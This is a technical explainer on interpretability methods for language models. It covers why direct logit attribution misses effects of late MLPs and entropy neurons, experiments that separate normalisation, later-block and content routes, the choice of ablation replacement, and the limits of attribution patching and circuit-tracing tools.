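| Model | Answers that changed source | Percentile among random sets | Neither to prompt, entropy neurons | Neither to prompt, random neurons |
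|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% | 0.2% |

Entropy neurons had more effect than most random sets of neurons, but they changed the source of at most one answer in a hundred. The paper describes them as holding back copying from the prompt in favour of learned facts. In most of the models, though, the extra copying came from answers that had matched neither the prompt nor a learned fact. Mistral was the only model where answers switched from a learned fact to the prompt clearly more often than with random neurons, at 2.2% compared with 0.6%.

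In Llama 3 and Mistral, whose RMSNorm has no bias, these changes can't have come from the normalisation scale, so the ablated neurons must have changed some logits directly. Setting Llama 3's entropy neurons to three standard deviations above their average changed the source of 99.5% of answers, so their direct effect on the logits can be large at unusual activations.

The way the researchers selected neurons may explain this. They counted 40 of GPT-2 Small's 768 directions as the effective null space, whereas Stolfo and colleagues counted 12. They also didn't require long output vectors, and in Llama 3 the selected neurons had relatively short ones, which affect the stream's length less. Some neurons classed as entropy neurons therefore also affect answers directly, and DLA would detect that part of their effect.

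### How much of DLA's omission the scale explains

Researchers have found last-layer neurons that write mostly into weakly read directions in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. In the smaller GPT-2 models, these neurons are known to act through the normalisation scale, because freezing the scale and removing LayerNorm give the same result. Frozen-scale tests also support this for LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but in Gemma and Pythia the scale seems to account for only part of the effect.

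The normalisation scale accounts for more of what DLA misses in some blocks than in others. For the final MLP, it accounts for everything DLA misses when every token is scored, but that amount may be small. In GPT-2 Medium, the top three entropy neurons together change the loss by about 0.0025.

Later blocks can also respond to earlier MLPs, and no comparable result shows that the normalisation scale dominates in that case. The evidence on self-repair suggests that it often doesn't. Rushing and Nanda attributed only part of self-repair to the final normalisation, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that backup heads in GPT-2 Small still respond to the loss of the main heads when every LayerNorm's scale is frozen.

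The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm would allow a more direct check. In those models, an MLP write that scores zero on every token can affect the prediction only through later blocks. If low-scoring late MLPs have about as large an effect in those models as in the control models, the normalisation scale was not their main route. Baroni and colleagues' ablations covered attention heads and single neurons, so they don't settle this for whole MLP blocks.

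## Experiments that tell the routes apart

When a late MLP scores close to zero under direct logit attribution (DLA) but ablating it changes the prediction, five measurements can show which route the effect takes. They all concern the vector that the MLP writes at the position where the model makes its prediction. All five need to use the same texts and the same replacement for that vector, because a different replacement can have a different effect.

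1. Take the change in the write, Δm (the replacement minus the original), and calculate its direct score on every token, with the normalisation scale at its original value, S. Centre the scores and compare the target token with its closest rivals.
2. Replace the write and let all later blocks recompute. Do this once with the final scale recomputed too, and once with the scale held at S.
3. With the scale still held at S, let only the later MLP blocks react to the replacement. Then let only the later attention blocks react.
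4. Split the write into a part in the effective null space of W_U and a remainder that W_U reads. Replace each part separately.
5. Swap the null-space part for a random vector of the same length in the same space, keeping the length of the whole stream unchanged.

Stolfo and colleagues ran the second measurement on last-layer neurons, which have no later blocks to affect. For an earlier MLP, later blocks respond in both runs, so the difference between the runs measures only the effect of the final division. It helps to report both this difference and the share of the total effect that disappears when the scale stays at S. Stolfo and colleagues preferred the share because a neuron that strongly promotes one token can also change the scale a lot, so the scale's effect alone could look large even if the neuron acts mostly directly on the logits.

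### Letting one kind of block react

The third measurement is a form of path patching, which *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents as a formal way to state and test claims about which parts of a model produce a behaviour. *Observable Propagation* (2023) describes the simplest case, a single connection between two components. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt and on a "dirty" one that leads to different behaviour. The later component's input is the sum of everything earlier components wrote, so they replace the earlier component's clean output with its dirty one in that sum and nowhere else. They measure how much the model's output changes. For a longer route, they repeat the replacement at each component along it.

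Path patching experiments differ in what they freeze. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. To measure one head's direct effect on the logits, the researchers replaced its output and froze all the other heads, but let the MLPs and the normalisation recompute. Their "direct effect" therefore includes later MLPs' responses to the change, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

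Holding every later attention block's output at its original value while recomputing the later MLPs in order lets the change reach the logits only directly or through one or more of those MLPs. Freezing the MLPs and recomputing the attention blocks does the same for the attention routes. Subtracting the change's direct effect from each result leaves the indirect part. Neither run includes routes that pass through both kinds of block, so their effects remain in the unexplained part of the total effect.

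### Separating length from content

The split in the fourth measurement depends on how many directions count as the null space, so it helps to repeat the measurement with several cutoffs. The readable part can also act indirectly, because the input matrices of later blocks may read the same directions as W_U. A large effect from the readable part is therefore evidence of a direct route only if the third measurement shows that the outputs of later blocks change little.

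The fifth measurement tests whether the null-space part matters only for its length. Giving the random vector the same length isn't enough, because the stream's length also depends on the angle between the write and the rest of the stream.

Let n be the null-space part of the write and z the null-space part of everything else in the final stream. Replacing n with a vector of the same length can change the length of n + z. For example, if z is (3, 0, 0) and n is (−2, 1, 0), their sum has length 1.41, but replacing n with (0, 1, 2) raises that to 3.74. The length of the sum stays the same if the replacement keeps the component of n along z and randomises only the direction of the rest. The vector (−2, 0, 1) is one such replacement, and its sum with z has length 1.41.

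Later blocks normalise their inputs, so the residual stream's norm should match there too. If nearly all of n lies along z, there is almost nothing left to randomise, and the test provides little evidence.

### What each explanation predicts

| Measurement | Visible but misread | Final normalisation | Translation by later layers | Response in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scores on all tokens | Explain most of the effect | Near zero | Small compared with the total effect | Small compared with the total effect |
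| Scale held at S | Effect remains | Most of the effect disappears | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| Only later MLPs or only later attention react | Little change beyond the direct effect | Little change | Large change, similar across texts | Large change that varies with the text |
| Replace each part of the write | Readable part has the effect | Null-space part has the effect | Mostly the null-space part has the effect | Either part may have the effect |
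| Random null-space part, same stream length | Prediction stays the same | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes | Prediction changes if later blocks read that part |

The normalisation account also predicts that the output's entropy will change much more than the ranking of the tokens, as Baroni and colleagues found when they ablated three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium.

We can tell translation from a response in context by repeating the third measurement on many texts and checking whether one matrix, such as the Jacobian lens, predicts the changes. Only the first two columns apply to the final MLP.

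### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An MLP is a few layers before the end of a model, and the target token's logit is 5.00 higher than the next-highest logit.

| What changes | Target's lead | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.00 | |
| Only the write, with later blocks and scale fixed | 4.90 | −0.10 |
| Later MLPs react, scale fixed | 3.90 | −1.10 |
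| Later attention reacts, scale fixed | 4.50 | −0.50 |
| All later blocks react, scale fixed | 3.00 | −2.00 |
| All later blocks and the scale react | 3.15 | −1.85 |
| Replace only the readable part, everything reacts | 4.50 | −0.50 |
| Replace only the null-space part, everything reacts | 3.80 | −1.20 |
| Randomise the null-space part, everything reacts | 3.70 | −1.30 |

The write's direct effect is −0.10. Subtracting it from the next two results leaves −1.00 through later MLPs alone and −0.40 through later attention alone. These three effects sum to −1.50, but the total effect with a fixed scale is −2.00. The remaining −0.50 comes from routes through both kinds of block and from interactions between routes.

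The ablation also reduces the norm of the final residual stream by about 5%. Dividing by this smaller scale raises the remaining lead from 3.00 to 3.15, so the change in scale contributes +0.15 and the total effect is −1.85. DLA would have detected only 0.10 of this 1.85 drop.

Most of the effect comes from the null-space part, and randomising that part does as much damage as replacing it. The random vectors kept the stream's length the same, so length alone can't explain the effect. Later blocks seem to use the content of the write.

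The four-term accounting from the first section would divide the same −2.00 differently. The direct scores of later MLPs might fall by 1.30 and those of later attention blocks by 0.60. The MLPs' figure is larger than the 1.00 from path patching because it includes changes in their outputs caused by changes in attention.

### The choice of replacement

Ablation removes information that later blocks may need and replaces it with something else. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Spoofing can make the model process the text as if it were a different text, or give later blocks a combination of inputs that never occurred in training.

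One way to reduce spoofing is to replace a component's output with the constant vector that keeps the model's predictions on a task as close as possible to the original ones. The search for this vector uses gradient descent and starts from the component's mean output. In theory, no replacement that ignores the text can do less damage on average. A random replacement averages the damage from many fixed vectors, so it can't do less damage than the best of them.

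Li and Janson compared ablation methods on the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. It did 89% as much damage as counterfactual ablation, which uses the component's output on a copy of the prompt with different names. Rankings of components under optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with those under counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

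A large effect from zeroing a late MLP may therefore be mostly spoofing. But if an MLP promotes names on every prompt in the task, replacing its output with the mean leaves that contribution in place, so the experiment misses it. Replacing the output with the optimal constant can have the same problem.

The choice of replacement also affects the normalisation route. If a null-space write has the same length on every text but points in varying directions, its mean is shorter than any single write. Mean ablation then changes the stream's length in a way that resampling, on average, might not. A route that appears under both counterfactual and mean ablation is more convincing than one that appears only under zero ablation. Whatever the replacement, the direct scores have to use the same Δm as the ablation.

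### Effects that do not add up

The effects of blocking each route separately can add up to more or less than the effect of blocking them all at once. Suppose a later neuron's activation is its input minus 3, or zero if that is negative. The MLP's output adds 2 to the neuron's input directly and another 2 through an attention head, so the activation is 1. Blocking either route or both lowers the activation to zero. The separate effects therefore add up to 2, while the total effect is 1.

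Starting from the ablated run gives a different answer. Restoring either route alone raises the neuron's input to 2, which is too low to activate it, so neither route seems to have an effect. Running the third measurement in both directions reveals this kind of dependence, which assigning each route a fixed percentage of the total would hide.

### Where gradient estimates fail

Measuring effects exactly takes at least one run of the model per component, which is expensive for small components. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

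estimated effect = (replacement − original) · (gradient of the output measure at the original)

They found two common reasons why this estimate comes out near zero for components with a substantial effect.

Saturation can make a gradient estimate of a replacement's effect much too small. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and scores one of them 6 higher than the other, which gives that position an attention weight of 0.998. If a replacement lowers the difference by 8, the weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.02.

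Direct and indirect effects can also largely cancel. If a component's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10, so overestimating the size of the indirect effect by about 11% would bring the estimated total to zero.

Kramár and colleagues reduced the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key, and using the gradient only for the later steps. For the second, they calculated the estimate once for each layer with the gradient through that layer blocked, then averaged the absolute values. This reduces the cancellation but takes one backward pass per layer. They highlighted three MLP neurons that the original method had badly underestimated. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause, such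 as cancellation between indirect routes.

The attention fix helps less with a late MLP. It corrects the estimates for queries and keys, but the estimate for an MLP whose output changes those queries still relies on the ordinary gradient through the softmax. Such an MLP could have no direct logit attribution and a small gradient estimate, yet have a large effect when a researcher ablates it.

### Dormant pathways

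Replacing only part of a vector can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. For example, the residual stream might have one direction whose value varies from text to text but doesn't affect any later block, and a second whose value is always zero but would affect a later block if it weren't. The values along these two directions might be (1, 0) on one text and (−1, 0) on another.

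If a researcher patches the second text's component along the diagonal (1, 1) into the first text, the values become (0, −1). The later block responds to a value that never occurs on real text. This effect comes from combining an unused signal with a dormant pathway, but it makes the diagonal seem to carry information that the model uses.

In GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task, researchers swapped all the neuron activations of the layer 8 MLP between prompts with different name orders, which raised the correct name's lead by about 0.4 logits. They also searched for a single direction with a large effect, and swapping the activations along only that direction lowered the lead by about 1.3 logits. They could find a direction with an even larger effect in an MLP with random weights.

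Splitting a write by the null space of W_U is less risky than searching for the direction with the largest effect, because the unembedding fixes the split in advance. But the experiment can still combine a readable part and a null-space part that never occur together, and random vectors can activate a dormant pathway.

The fifth measurement is therefore more informative when the prediction stays the same. If the prediction changes, either later blocks depended on the original content or they reacted to the unusual vector. One way to check is to replace the null-space part with null-space parts from other texts, adjusted to keep the residual stream's norm the same. If these replacements also change the prediction, the content probably mattered.

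### What faster methods hold fixed

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 score many components at once. Most freeze parts of the network to make the calculation linear, so they can't detect effects that pass through the frozen parts.

*Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, replaces a model's MLPs with a separately trained network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. It freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for one prompt and draws a graph of how features affect each other and the logits. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making such graphs, also includes nodes for the replacement's errors and lets researchers change features in the model to check the graph.

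A feature in this network can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs, so the graph may show one step where the original model uses a chain of MLPs. This would hide the difference between a direct write and one that later layers translate. The graph also doesn't explain the frozen attention weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by explaining the weights in terms of pairs of features.

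In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) work with the model's own neurons and need no replacement network. They freeze the same parts as Golden's detached Jacobian (attention weights, normalisation divisors and the nonlinear factor in each activation), then run one backward pass. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. They tested this on the original model, with the other neurons set to their averages, so freezing those parts doesn't seem to have caused serious errors on this task.

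Each neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers, and both may depend on the same earlier write. Arora and colleagues halve the gradient through each multiplication, which keeps the total attribution constant from layer to layer but doesn't ensure that it accurately predicts the effect of ablation. If a write raises both numbers from 1 to 2, their product rises from 1 to 4, so removing the write lowers it by 3. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 4, and the halved gradient predicts a fall of 2.

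Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *ADAG* to describe neurons by their effects on later outputs. They argue that reading a neuron only through the unembedding ignores its influence on later positions. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a token was at an earlier position more than half the time, though contributions became more local in later layers. Studying only the predicting position therefore misses less for late MLPs than for early ones.

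Layer-wise target propagation, from Jantsch and colleagues, also follows effects through the queries and keys that determine where a head attends. It keeps the normalisation divisors fixed and leaves out second-order terms, so it can miss effects that depend on two inputs changing together. By default it gives equal weight to the content a component passes on and to the gates and attention scores that control that content, but scores for single components were more accurate with about 80% of the weight on control.

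For all 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B on the name-completion task, the rank correlation between the scores and exact patching was 0.39. It rose to 0.905 among heads with a real effect, so agreement is good for the heads that matter most, but the comparison didn't include MLPs.

Key-value attribution starts from direct logit attribution. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) calculate each component's centred direct score with the scale fixed, then divide that score among the earlier components that supplied its input. They repeat the division until all the credit reaches the input tokens. A late MLP with no direct score can therefore receive credit for its contribution to a later component that has one.

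But the method passes no credit back from a component with a direct score of zero, so an MLP that changes the model's confidence by activating an entropy neuron would get no credit for that change. Chen and colleagues also warn that MLPs and early heads can get large scores just because many paths run through them. They tested the method only on name completion, where it recovered three known connections between heads in GPT-2 Small.

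*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses only direct scores to look for attention heads that find a relevant passage in a long text and write towards the answer, even when the answer's words don't appear in that passage. Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B lowered a measure of word overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0, while ablating 50 heads chosen by the best existing method lowered it only to 0.292.

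One paper names three sources of error in direct scores: the final normalisation rescales a component's output, later heads strengthen or cancel it, and later MLPs transform it nonlinearly. The paper argues that a tuned lens can in principle correct the first two, which it treats as linear, but not the third. The first two are linear only if the normalisation scale and the attention weights stay fixed. Exact patching of single heads gave a rather different ranking, sharing only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma 3 12B.

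| Method | What it holds fixed | What it can miss about a late MLP |
|---|---|---|
| *Circuit Tracing* | Attention weights and normalisation divisors | Changes in attention or scale, and chains of MLPs that one feature replaces |
| Neuron circuits (Arora and colleagues) | Attention weights, divisors and activation factors | Changes in attention or scale, and neurons switching on or off |
| Target propagation (Jantsch and colleagues) | Divisors, with other parts made linear | Changes in scale and strongly nonlinear effects |
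| Key-value attribution (Chen and colleagues) | The scale and the rest of the original run | Help to components with no direct score, and what would happen without the MLP |
| Direct scores (Gema and colleagues) | Everything after the component | All indirect effects |

These methods help choose which components to ablate, but checking only the highest-ranked ones won't reveal what a method systematically misses. Similarly, *APP* (2025) notes that automated circuit searches can leave out components that work against the correct answer. Kramár and colleagues suggest also ablating random groups of the low-ranked components. If ablating them has little effect, the method probably hasn't missed much, although opposing effects within a group can cancel. Tests of confidence neurons have to measure entropy or probabilities, because these neurons may have little effect on a single logit difference.
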